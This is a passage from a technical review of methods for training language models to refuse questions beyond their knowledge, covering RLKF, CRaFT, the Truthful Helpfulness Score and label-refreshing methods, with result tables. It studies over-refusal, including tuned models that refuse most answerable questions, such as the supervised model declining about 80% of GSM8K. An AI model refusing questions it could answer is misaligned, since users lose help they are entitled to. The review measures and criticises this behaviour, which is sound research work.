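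Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested how much similar scores change when a model merely becomes more cautious. They gave five models prompts that encouraged more or less refusal. Answered precision and an F-score combining it with accuracy both changed by about half their value on average. Their alternative, the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. They estimate it by asking the refused questions again with refusal forbidden. The index changed by about 18% on average, ignoring direction. Xu and colleagues did no such second run, and acknowledge that they couldn't count how many of the refused questions the model could have answered.

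### Results on arithmetic

The experiments used 10,000 arithmetic problems to train the reward model, 3,000 as prompts for PPO and 1,000 for testing. GSM8K supplied another 2,000 questions for the reward model and 1,000 prompts for PPO. The supervised baseline learned to write the preferred response to each of the 10,000 arithmetic problems. The results are percentages of all test questions, apart from the reliability score:

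| Method | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | Refused | Reliability | GSM8K: correct | Wrong | Refused | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 73.8 | 1.6 | 26.2 |
| Untuned, cautious prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 10.4 | 35.7 | 53.9 | 35.2 |
| PPO, fixed rewards | 27.6 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 51.6 | 8.6 | 40.4 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| PPO, helpfulness reward model | 27.4 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 49.1 | 17.4 | 57.1 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
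| Supervised | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 79.8 | 20.8 |
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 41.5 |

RLKF's refusals on arithmetic mostly replaced wrong answers. Compared with the untuned model without a system prompt, the trained model's share of correct answers fell by about 4 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 47. Precision on answered questions rose from 37.8% to 72.8%. Some of this improvement may come from a simple rule about which operations to refuse, because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the question. The trained model refused 4% of additions, 57% of subtractions, 73% of divisions and 90% of multiplications.

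Supervised tuning has a higher reliability score than RLKF, 61.2 against 56.5, because it unexpectedly made the model better at arithmetic. Training the model on its own correct answers raised the share of problems it solved from 36.1% to 52.4%. The tuned model refused fewer than one problem in ten and gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the RLKF model.

But the two scores aren't on the same scale, because each model's answer rate sets its $\alpha$. A refusal by the supervised model counts for 0.90 of a correct answer, and one by the RLKF model counts for 0.44. If $\alpha$ is 0.44 for both models, they tie at about 57, and if it is 0.90, the RLKF model leads 83 to 61. The supervised model is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

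Xu and colleagues also ran RLKF on top of the supervised model. Wrong answers fell from 37.8% to 11.8%, but correct answers fell by over a third, from 52.4% to 33.1%, almost back to the level of RLKF alone. Stale labels might be part of the cause if the reward model still reflected the weaker, original model, but a general push towards refusal could produce the same result.

The fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 did worse on arithmetic than a learned reward model, with 32.4% wrong, even though they came from an exact answer key. Xu and colleagues tuned the PPO settings very little and trained for one pass, so this result is weak evidence about fixed rewards in general.

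### GSM8K and the missing baseline

On GSM8K, the supervised model refused about 80% of the questions and got 23.2% of the rest right. The RLKF model refused about 43% and got 29.6% of the rest right. Xu and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning overfits and that RLKF generalizes.

The comparison is not a fair test because RLKF trained on GSM8K questions, without their answers, both in the reward model and during PPO. The supervised baseline trained only on arithmetic, so GSM8K was a held-out domain for it. A fairer baseline would be a supervised model that also trains on GSM8K questions with agreement labels, as Tjandra and colleagues' method would allow.

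PPO with the helpfulness reward model is a better control, because it used the same prompts as RLKF. It answered 17.4% of GSM8K questions correctly and 57.1% incorrectly, compared with 17.0% and 40.4% for RLKF. Familiarity with the prompts can't explain the difference in wrong answers, so the new preference pairs must have helped. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the arithmetic pairs from that of the unlabelled GSM8K pairs.

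If each tuned model could still answer the 24.6% of GSM8K questions that the untuned model got right, RLKF refused about 31% of the questions it could answer and 46% of those it couldn't. The supervised model refused 81% and 79%, so its refusals were unrelated to whether it could answer. On the $d'$ scale used for the Idk models, these rates give RLKF a score of about 0.4, which is only slightly better than chance, compared with about 2.1 on arithmetic. RLKF's reliability score on GSM8K, 41.5, is also only slightly above the 38.8 that Llama-2-Chat could have reached by refusing at random. No other GSM8K score in the table exceeds 38.8.

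An and Xu give a more controlled comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised tuning, since they used only ParaRel to train with both methods. One of their baselines uses the same semantic-entropy data as supervised tuning but trains with reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 8B, switching to reinforcement learning raised their F1-based score by 17.3 points on TriviaQA, 9.5 on Natural Questions and 26.0 on SciQ. The score also rose on all three datasets for Qwen2.5 7B. With Llama, their own agreement-based reward added a further 5.8, 11.8 and 5.3 points.

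These gains hold on datasets that neither method was trained on, which makes them stronger evidence than the GSM8K result. But the training algorithm isn't the only difference between the methods, because the reinforcement-learning models write an answer first and then mark it "sure" or "unsure", while the supervised models have to refuse without attempting an answer. Having the model's own answer in context may make the decision easier.

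### What the unlabelled pairs taught the reward model

Xu and colleagues also tested the reward model on its own, with different training data. The test pairs followed the first rule and used true answers, including for GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher, so 50 is chance:

| Training pairs | GSM8K: all samples correct | Some correct | None correct | GSM8K average | Arithmetic average |
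|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 95.0 | 73.0 | 27.3 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| Helpfulness and unlabelled GSM8K | 42.9 | 52.0 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| Helpfulness and arithmetic | 91.6 | 71.2 | 41.6 | 57.9 | 84.4 |
| All three | 70.6 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 84.3 |

The helpfulness reward model scores a wrong answer above a refusal nearly three times in four, which confirms the problem Xu and colleagues set out to fix. Training on arithmetic pairs mostly corrects this for arithmetic, but on GSM8K the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher more than half the time. Adding the unlabelled GSM8K pairs raises accuracy on questions beyond the model's knowledge from 41.6% to 64.9%, and the overall average by nine points.

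Those pairs also lower accuracy on questions the model always gets right, from 91.6% to 70.6%. The mean of the two groups hardly changes, from 66.6% to 67.8%. The unlabelled pairs therefore seem to have changed how strongly the reward model favours refusal on GSM8K, rather than how well it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The average improves because a small 2023 model fails most GSM8K questions, so a shift towards refusal is right more often than wrong. This is still useful because agreement on unlabelled questions indicates roughly how hard a new domain is for the model, and a developer can collect it without paying for answers. When Xu and colleagues left out the arithmetic pairs, the noisy GSM8K pairs gave results close to chance.

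Partly known questions were also hard for Liang and colleagues' reward models, despite their fuller ranking. Across five models, accuracy was 82% to 89% on unknown questions but 58% to 78% on partly known ones.

### Checking agreement at test time

A developer could skip the training and instead measure agreement among sampled answers whenever a user asks a question. Xu and colleagues tried this by sampling five responses per question and using a second call to extract the answer from each. This requires ten calls per question, compared with one for RLKF.

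| Method | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | Reliability | GSM8K: correct | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.5 | 17.0 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Agreement | 37.9 | 20.1 | 62.3 | 20.1 | 22.9 | 44.6 |

On arithmetic, the agreement method gives more correct answers than RLKF but also more wrong ones, so the choice depends on how much harm errors do. On GSM8K, it gives more correct answers and little more than half as many wrong ones. Its precision on answered questions is about 47%, compared with 29.6% for RLKF. Some of this advantage may come from voting, since the most common of five answers is right more often than a single one. Even so, the RLKF model evidently learned only part of what the samples show about its knowledge.

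Another check needs only one call to the model, and refuses when the probabilities the model gives to its own tokens fall below a cut-off. The cut-off did not transfer between domains. One chosen on 100 arithmetic problems led the model to refuse about 1% of GSM8K questions, while one chosen on 100 GSM8K questions made it refuse 58% of them, with a reliability score of 38.2. RLKF does not require the developer to choose a cut-off, although its unlabelled pairs appear to serve much the same purpose.

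## CRaFT: correcting labels that conflict or go stale

RLKF, like most of the methods before it, takes its labels from the untuned model and never revises them. Zhu and colleagues argue that such labels cause over-refusal in two ways. Some labels conflict because two questions that the model represents almost identically get opposite targets. Others go stale as training changes what the model can answer. Their method, CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), keeps R-Tuning's replacement targets and supervised loss and changes only which questions go into the training set.

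### Similar questions with opposite targets

Zhu and colleagues use two airports to illustrate a conflict. When asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, the model correctly answers "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, but the expected answer is Rockford. Replacement keeps the answer to the first question and makes "I don't know" the target for the second. After tuning, the model refuses both questions.

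A little calculus explains why. A small training step of size $\eta$ on question $u$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_u$, so it changes the loss on another question $o$ by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_o \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_o \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_u.$$

If two questions have similar representations and the same target, their gradients point in similar directions and each step helps both. If the targets are opposite, the gradients tend to oppose each other, and learning to refuse the Rockford question partly undoes learning to answer the O'Hare one. Refusals outnumber answers four to one in Zhu and colleagues' training data, so they have the stronger pull. (*GRAIT* (2025) uses gradients to choose the training questions.)

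To count conflicts, Zhu and colleagues define the conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS). Let $r_i$ be the model's representation of question $i$, taken from its last hidden layer. For each unknown question, they find the known question with the most similar representation and check whether the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau_{\text{sim}}$:

$$\text{CRSS} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{unk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{unk}}} \mathbf{1}\Big(\max_{j \in D_{\text{known}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau_{\text{sim}}\Big)$$

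Even at a strict threshold of 0.97, a substantial share of unknown questions had a known near-twin. Choosing questions by certainty as well as correctness lowered the rate a lot on MMLU and less on TriviaQA. The measure supports the idea that conflicts are common, but it doesn't establish how much harm they do. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether the questions with near-twins are the ones the tuned model wrongly refuses, which would help show this.

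### Why certainty varies more smoothly than correctness

On a multiple-choice question, the final representation $r$ determines the probability $p_a$ of each option $a$. Certainty is the negative entropy of these probabilities,

$$\sigma(r) = \sum_{a} p_a(r) \ln p_a(r),$$

which runs from $-\ln 4$ (all four options equally likely) to 0 (one option certain). It depends only on $r$. Correctness is $p_t(r)$, the probability of the correct option $t$, so it also depends on the answer key, which isn't in the representation.

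Suppose that on two questions the model gives 60% to B, 30% to C and 5% to each of the others. The certainty is −0.97 both times. If the correct answer is B for the first question and C for the second, the correctness is 0.6 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 puts the questions in opposite groups.

The appendix to Zhu and colleagues' paper instead attributes the jumps to discontinuities in the softmax function, which turns the model's scores into probabilities. But softmax is continuous, and the gradient they derive for $p_t$ exists everywhere. Their conclusion still holds if one attributes the jumps to the answer key and the threshold.

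Because certainty changes smoothly with $r$, two questions with very different certainties can't have nearly the same representation. So if the training set contains only known questions with high certainty and unknown questions with low certainty, the two groups' representations must be some distance apart. The argument is looser for open-ended questions, because Zhu and colleagues measure their certainty from whole sampled answers.

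This selection leaves out confident mistakes. If the model places Rockford's airport in Chicago with high confidence, CRaFT drops the question, so the model isn't trained to refuse similar ones. Tan and colleagues found that these self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors.

Including them might not have helped much. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on real associations with the subject, as "Chicago" does here, from wrong answers that don't. Refusal training on the second kind transferred poorly to the first, where the refusal rate fell to 28%. Even training on the first kind gave only 33%. The paper attributes this to the hidden states behind the first kind of error, which vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a consistent pattern of refusal.

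### Evidence that fine-tuning changes what a model gets right

A stale label is correct at first but becomes wrong as training changes what the model can answer. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the untuned model wrongly answers "one" when asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", so its training target is "I don't know". Partway through training, the model would correctly answer "three", but the target is still "I don't know".

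*Gradual Learning* has already given some evidence of such changes, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, show which questions are most likely to change. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions about people, places and works. Each question appeared in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 samples, then sorted the questions into four categories. After fine-tuning the model on other questions, they measured its accuracy on test questions in each category:

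| Category | Most likely answer before tuning | Share of dataset | Accuracy after short tuning, natural mix | After 50 epochs, natural mix | After 50 epochs, unknown facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | 24% | 98.0 | 95.5 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | 23% | 67.6 | 61.7 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some samples are | 17% | 14.1 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
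| Unknown | Never right, and no sample is | 36% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

After short tuning on the natural mix, the model got about one in seven weakly known questions right, although before tuning its most likely answer had been wrong with all ten prompts. It still got nearly all of the unknown questions wrong. How many labels go stale therefore depends on how a method defines "unknown". Few should go stale if the label requires every sample to be wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' Absolute scheme. R-Tuning samples only one answer per question, so its uncertain set also includes weakly known questions and some maybe-known ones, whose labels are the ones that go stale.

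Labels can also go stale in the other direction. Fifty epochs on unknown facts alone left the model with 55.8% accuracy on questions it had previously got right with every prompt. To estimate the size of this effect, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to test accuracy, using the known and unknown training examples that the model had learned so far ($N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$) as shares of the dataset $D$:

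$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

If half the dataset is unknown facts and the model learns them all, it loses about four points. The two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0 on kinds of fact missing from the training data, so the harm extends beyond the topics the model was trained on.

They also tried using "I don't know" as the target for unknown facts. When half of the training facts were unknown, ordinary tuning got 43.0% of test questions right at its best point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. With refusal targets, the model got 61.8% of the questions it attempted right at both points. But the share it attempted fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so its correct answers fell from about 36.3% of all questions to 34.4%. Refusal targets thus prevented much of the damage from longer training.

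Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They suggest that a tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B, and offer this as a hypothetical explanation of some hallucinations. This suggests one way labels could go stale, but doesn't indicate how many do. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that names a model has just learned as answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

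### Rehearsal training as a forecast

To predict which labels will go stale, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on questions it already answers correctly and confidently, then test it again on all the training questions. They call this rehearsal training. Such questions teach the model little that is new, so the changes should show how its existing knowledge shifts under fine-tuning. They tried several amounts of rehearsal with Llama 3 8B and counted the questions with an initial correctness below 0.5 that improved. The last column follows from their counts:

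| Dataset | Rehearsal examples | Questions initially below 0.5 | Of these, improved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 | 64% |
| MMLU | 500 | 5,175 | 3,252 | 63% |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 | 69% |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 5,175 | 3,551 | 69% |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 42,457 | 5,102 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 42,457 | 5,061 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 | 23% |

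The main text cites the 69% for MMLU as confirmation that labels go stale. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because correctness on MMLU is a probability, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as an improvement even though the model would still answer wrongly. The TriviaQA figures, in the appendix, are far lower.

The same counts also suggest that rehearsal made the model less confident overall. With 1,000 rehearsal examples, correctness rose on 69% of the questions that started below 0.5 but on only 13% of those that started at or above it. A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern, because it raises low probabilities of the right option and lowers high ones. Many of the "improving" questions may therefore never have become answerable.

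On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so a question the model partly knows can score higher the second time by luck. Zhu and colleagues don't report retesting the untuned model to see how often this happens. On the other hand, they rehearsed Llama 3 on TriviaQA at a learning rate of one millionth, an eighth of the rate they used for refusal training, so the refusal training could easily change more than the rehearsal did.

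### The selection procedure

CRaFT builds its training set as follows:

1. Measure correctness $\mu$ and certainty $\sigma$ for every question. On MMLU these are the probability of the correct option and the negative entropy. On TriviaQA, the model answers ten times at temperature 1.0. Correctness is then sampled accuracy, and certainty is the average cosine similarity between the answers after a small separate model has turned them into vectors.
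2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for three epochs on 1,000 questions with almost perfect scores. On MMLU this means a correctness of at least 0.99, and on TriviaQA it means that both measures are at least 0.995.
3. Measure correctness again and compute the change $\Delta\mu$.
4. Put questions with $\mu$ at or above the knowledge threshold into the known pool. Put the others into the unknown pool, except for those that are improving, which are dropped from the data.
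5. Sort both pools by certainty. Keep the most certain known questions with their correct answers, and the least certain unknown questions with "I don't know" as the target.
6. Fine-tune the original model, not the rehearsed copy, on the result. The training set has 5,000 questions for MMLU or 10,000 for TriviaQA, with four refusals for every answer.

Some of the published formulas contain misprints. The changes in correctness and certainty should be

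$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{rehearsed}} - \mu_{\text{original}}, \qquad \Delta\sigma = \sigma_{\text{rehearsed}} - \sigma_{\text{original}},$$

but Zhu and colleagues print both as the new correctness minus the old certainty. They also put a minus sign in front of the certainty formula for multiple choice, which turns it into plain entropy. Sorting by that would select the known questions the model is least sure of. The text and the stated range both make clear that they meant negative entropy.

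The paper is also inconsistent about step 4. The algorithm keeps an unknown question only if its correctness fell, while the diagram's caption excludes only those whose correctness rose. The difference matters a great deal on TriviaQA, because a question that the model missed ten times out of ten can't get any worse, and the algorithm's rule would therefore discard all of the clearest unknown questions. The caption's rule is the more sensible reading.

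The MMLU numbers are also puzzling. A set of 5,000 questions with four refusals per answer needs 4,000 refusals. But of the 5,175 questions where Llama 3's correctness was below 0.5, 3,571 were improving, which leaves only about 1,600 to refuse. Either the training set had far fewer refusals than stated, or the threshold was above 0.5. A higher threshold would train the model to refuse some questions even when it gives the right option more than half the probability.

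The method measures $\Delta\sigma$, but the algorithm never uses it. More importantly, rehearsal forecasts the drift only once, before refusal training starts, and the method doesn't check during training whether the remaining labels are still right. Rehearsal also forecasts the effect of training on correct answers to easy questions, whereas the actual training data is 80% refusals.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

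To compare results, Zhu and colleagues plot each model as a point, with its correct rate on one axis and its wrong rate on the other. Let $E_1 = (P_{c1}, P_{w1})$ be the untuned model, $E_2 = (P_{c2}, P_{w2})$ the tuned one, $A = (1, 0)$ a perfect model and $O$ the origin. The Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) is a ratio of two cross products:

$$\text{THS} = \frac{\overrightarrow{OE_2} \times \overrightarrow{OE_1}}{\overrightarrow{OA} \times \overrightarrow{OE_1}} = \frac{P_{c2}P_{w1} - P_{w2}P_{c1}}{P_{w1}} = P_{c2} - P_{w2}\,\frac{P_{c1}}{P_{w1}}$$

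The score is the correct rate minus the wrong rate, after multiplying the wrong rate by the untuned model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. On MMLU, the untuned Llama 3 8B gets 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, a ratio of 2.02. After CRaFT, the rates are 53.3% and 9.6%, so the score is 53.3 − 9.6 × 2.02, or 33.9. The published score is 34.0, and the difference is due to rounding.

An untuned model scores 0, and so does one that refuses everything. Refusing at random lowers both rates in proportion and also leaves the score at 0, so this score avoids the main weakness of Xu and colleagues' reliability score. If tuning changes only which questions the model refuses, the formula simplifies further. With $R_u$ as the refusal rate on questions the untuned model got wrong and $R_k$ as the rate on those it got right,

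$$\text{THS} = P_{c1}(R_u - R_k).$$

Yang and colleagues' honesty score depends on the same difference but, unlike THS, doesn't account for damage to the model's knowledge. Zhu and colleagues construct two models that both answer 30% of questions correctly, one with 20% wrong and the other with 15%. The honesty score is slightly higher for the first, 0.800 to 0.794, because the second refuses more of the questions the untuned model got right and answers others correctly in their place. THS is higher for the second, 0.15 to 0.10.

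The penalty for an error varies widely, however, because it depends on how the untuned model performs on each dataset. A wrong answer from Llama 3 cancels out 4.1 correct ones on ARC-c, a set of difficult school science questions, but only 0.68 on Natural Questions. Errors therefore count least on the datasets where the untuned model makes the most of them, and scores from different datasets or models aren't comparable.

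### Results

Zhu and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on other MMLU questions and on ARC-c. Separately, they trained on TriviaQA and tested on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions. Their baseline is replacement with labels based on correctness, which Zhu and colleagues' project page calls "R-Tuning". "Certainty only" leaves out the rehearsal filter, and "rehearsal only" leaves out the sorting by certainty. Each cell gives the percentage correct, the percentage wrong and the THS. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the results were:

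| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | ARC-c (held out) | Natural Questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.6 / 52.8 / 0 | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0 | 53.9 / 46.0 / 0 | 29.3 / 70.7 / 0 |
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 36.4 / 38.9 / 3.9 | 37.0 / 21.7 / 11.5 | 44.4 / 35.7 / 2.6 | 20.8 / 38.6 / 4.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.9 / 53.1 / 1.2 | 48.6 / 44.5 / −3.7 | 54.5 / 45.5 / 1.2 | 18.3 / 50.2 / −2.5 |
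| Replacement | 44.5 / 39.6 / 11.3 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 19.7 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 11.1 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 4.7 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 / 36.4 / 12.5 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 23.3 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 12.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 6.5 |
| Certainty only | 39.7 / 31.0 / 13.0 | 45.2 / 20.5 / 21.1 | 51.4 / 32.3 / 13.5 | 21.2 / 38.8 / 5.2 |
| Rehearsal only | 38.4 / 32.1 / 11.5 | 38.5 / 15.7 / 20.1 | 52.5 / 32.9 / 13.9 | 14.6 / 22.1 / 5.4 |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they were:

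| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | ARC-c (held out) | Natural Questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 80.6 / 19.5 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 50.0 / 17.0 / 15.6 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 12.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 / 5.6 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 5.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 / 30.5 / 8.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / −21.8 | 80.3 / 19.7 / −1.3 | 21.0 / 48.5 / −11.7 |
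| Replacement | 63.9 / 21.6 / 20.4 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 18.8 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 / −0.1 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 34.0 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 21.5 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 21.4 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 0.4 |
| Certainty only | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 12.8 | 75.8 / 14.9 / 13.9 | 22.3 / 41.6 / −5.8 |
| Rehearsal only | 62.1 / 18.4 / 25.0 | 43.0 / 11.2 / 20.5 | 78.2 / 17.3 / 6.5 | 15.8 / 23.5 / −0.1 |

CRaFT has a higher THS than replacement in all eight comparisons. Most of the leads are small, between 0.5 and 3.6 points, and the two large ones are for Llama 3 on MMLU and ARC-c. (For Llama 2 on MMLU, the formula gives replacement 10.3 instead of the published 11.3, so CRaFT's lead there is probably about two points.)

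CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but these results don't show that it did, and its main effect is to reduce errors. In seven of the eight comparisons, CRaFT refuses more than replacement and gives fewer correct answers. On MMLU, for example, the Llama 3 model trained with CRaFT refuses about 37% of questions, compared with 14.5% for replacement, and its share of correct answers is 10.6 points lower. The exception is Llama 3 on Natural Questions, where correct answers rise from 17.2% with replacement to 19.0% with CRaFT.

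Some of CRaFT's gain on MMLU comes from refusing more readily. Assuming that tuning changed only the refusals, CRaFT refused 71% of the questions Llama 3 originally got wrong and 20% of those it got right, while replacement refused 35% and 4%. On the $d'$ scale used for the Idk models, CRaFT scores 1.39 and replacement 1.32, so they distinguish known from unknown questions almost equally well. A replacement model with a better refusal threshold could have scored about 33 on MMLU without any improvement in that ability.

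But fine-tuning on MMLU also improves the model's answers. If the reference is instead the ordinarily fine-tuned model, $d'$ is 1.21 for CRaFT and 0.85 for replacement, and moving the threshold would have brought replacement only to about 26. So the better threshold accounts for between 5 and 12 of the 13.6 points.

On Natural Questions, prompting the untuned Llama 3 to admit ignorance works better than CRaFT, with a THS of 5.0 against 0.4. The prompted model got 31.1% of the questions right and 38.6% wrong, a precision of 45% on the questions it answered. CRaFT's precision was 41%, compared with 40% for the untuned model when it answered everything and 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of CRaFT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from recovering the precision lost by training on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the training paradigm. For Llama 2, CRaFT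 beats the prompt, 6.5 to 4.8.

### What each correction contributes

Sorting by certainty as the only correction reduces over-refusal on open-ended questions. Llama 3 answers 49.1% of TriviaQA correctly, compared with 45.4% for replacement, and 22.3% of Natural Questions, compared with 17.2%. Llama 2 improves by similar amounts. But these models also make more errors, so Llama 3's THS falls by about six points on both datasets.

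The rehearsal filter has the opposite effect. Used alone, it raised the refusal rate above that of replacement in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.1 points for Llama 3 on ARC-c. One would expect it to lower the rate, because it removes refusal targets from questions the model may be learning to answer. A likely reason for the increase is that the procedure keeps the number of refusals fixed. For each improving question it drops, it includes one that the model is less likely to know, so the refusal examples become more consistent and perhaps easier to learn from.

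Among the tuned Llama 3 models, the full method, which combines both corrections, has the highest THS on all four datasets. Among the tuned Llama 2 models, it has the highest THS only on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On MMLU, certainty alone does slightly better, and on ARC-c either correction alone does better than both together.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of rehearsal examples. For Llama 2, this barely mattered, with scores from 23.2 to 23.9 on TriviaQA and from 6.2 to 6.7 on Natural Questions. For Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, it mattered much more:

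| Rehearsal examples | MMLU THS | ARC-c THS |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.7 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 28.4 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| 1,629 | 31.2 | 13.9 |

The main results use a setting of 1,000, which is the best on both datasets. At the other settings, CRaFT leads replacement by 7 to 11 points on MMLU and about 2 to 4 on ARC-c. The ARC-c results peak sharply at 1,000 for no obvious reason, so part of that peak may be chance.

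### Refreshing the labels as the model changes

Developers often train a model further after teaching it to refuse, and the order of the stages can matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied CRaFT and a separate method for refusing harmful requests to three families of models. Applying CRaFT after safety training substantially reduced the models' general ability and the number of factual questions they answered correctly. Applying CRaFT first preserved both, and the models learned both kinds of refusal.

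Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels by grading new answers at every step. For supervised training, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relabels the questions at several points while the model is learning new facts. The paper trains the model to judge whether it can answer a question by replying yes or no before answering.

Ordinary fine-tuning on facts can make such judgements out of date. It raised accuracy in all seven models tested, by 2 to 12 points, but in six of them the yes-or-no judgement became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The judgement worsened most in Qwen2.5 3B, where accuracy rose 12 points but the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Training the judgement again after the facts raised its AUROC to 0.790 and kept 11 of the 12 points of accuracy.

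Their method keeps two sets of added weights, $\kappa$ for facts and $\varphi$ for the judgement. While $\kappa$ trains, they save checkpoints $\kappa_0, \ldots, \kappa_T$ and test each one on every question $q$ in the set $Q$. Let $Y_t(q)$ be 1 if checkpoint $t$ answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They then freeze the checkpoints and train $\varphi$ on all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{|Q|(T+1)}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_{\kappa_t,\varphi}\big(Y_t(q) \mid q\big)$$

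A question can be labelled "no" at the first checkpoint and "yes" at the last. Each label is paired with the weights for which it is true, so the two don't contradict each other. CRaFT would discard such a question, but training on it here teaches the model to base its judgement on what it currently knows.

Fu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with three rounds of new TriviaQA facts. They compared a judgement trained once, in the first round, with one that they retrained in every round:

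| Round | Accuracy on held-out questions | AUROC, trained once | AUROC, retrained each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 66.1% | 0.754 | 0.797 |

The judgement trained once loses about 0.022 per round, while the retrained one stays level. This is the cleanest evidence that refreshing labels helps, because the two versions differ only in when they were trained. It also suggests that one set of stale labels does moderate harm, which builds up over repeated updates.

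The benefit seems specific to models whose knowledge is changing. EliCal, which starts from agreement and adds a few correctness labels, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on held-out questions when applied to the untuned model. Fu and colleagues' full method, which adds a final stage of reinforcement learning, reached 0.809 after one update. When they applied EliCal after a gentler form of fact training that preserved accuracy, it reached only 0.618, compared with 0.770 for the judgement trained across checkpoints. Even with the full method, the model predicted that it could answer 43% of the held-out questions it got wrong.

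The labels describe the model before $\varphi$ is added, so they don't reflect changes caused by the judgement training. Those changes appear small, with held-out accuracy rising from 67.9% to 69.9% when Fu and colleagues add $\varphi$. Keeping the judgement in separate weights probably helps limit them. CRaFT trains answers and refusals into the same weights, so its refusal training can alter the knowledge that its labels describe.

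## Choosing training examples by gradients and hidden states

CRaFT chooses its training questions mostly by the model's outputs, while two later methods use information from inside the model. GRAIT (Gradient-driven Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning) uses gradients to find the refusal examples that teach the model the most. GeoDe (Geometric Denoising) uses hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it processes text, to find the questions with the most reliable labels. Both fine-tune on replacement targets, as CRaFT does.

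### Influence as a product of gradients

*GRAIT* uses the same approximation as CRaFT's account of conflicting labels. The influence of a training example $o$ on another question $u$ is roughly how much a training step on $o$ lowers the loss on $u$:

$$I(o, u) = \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_o \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

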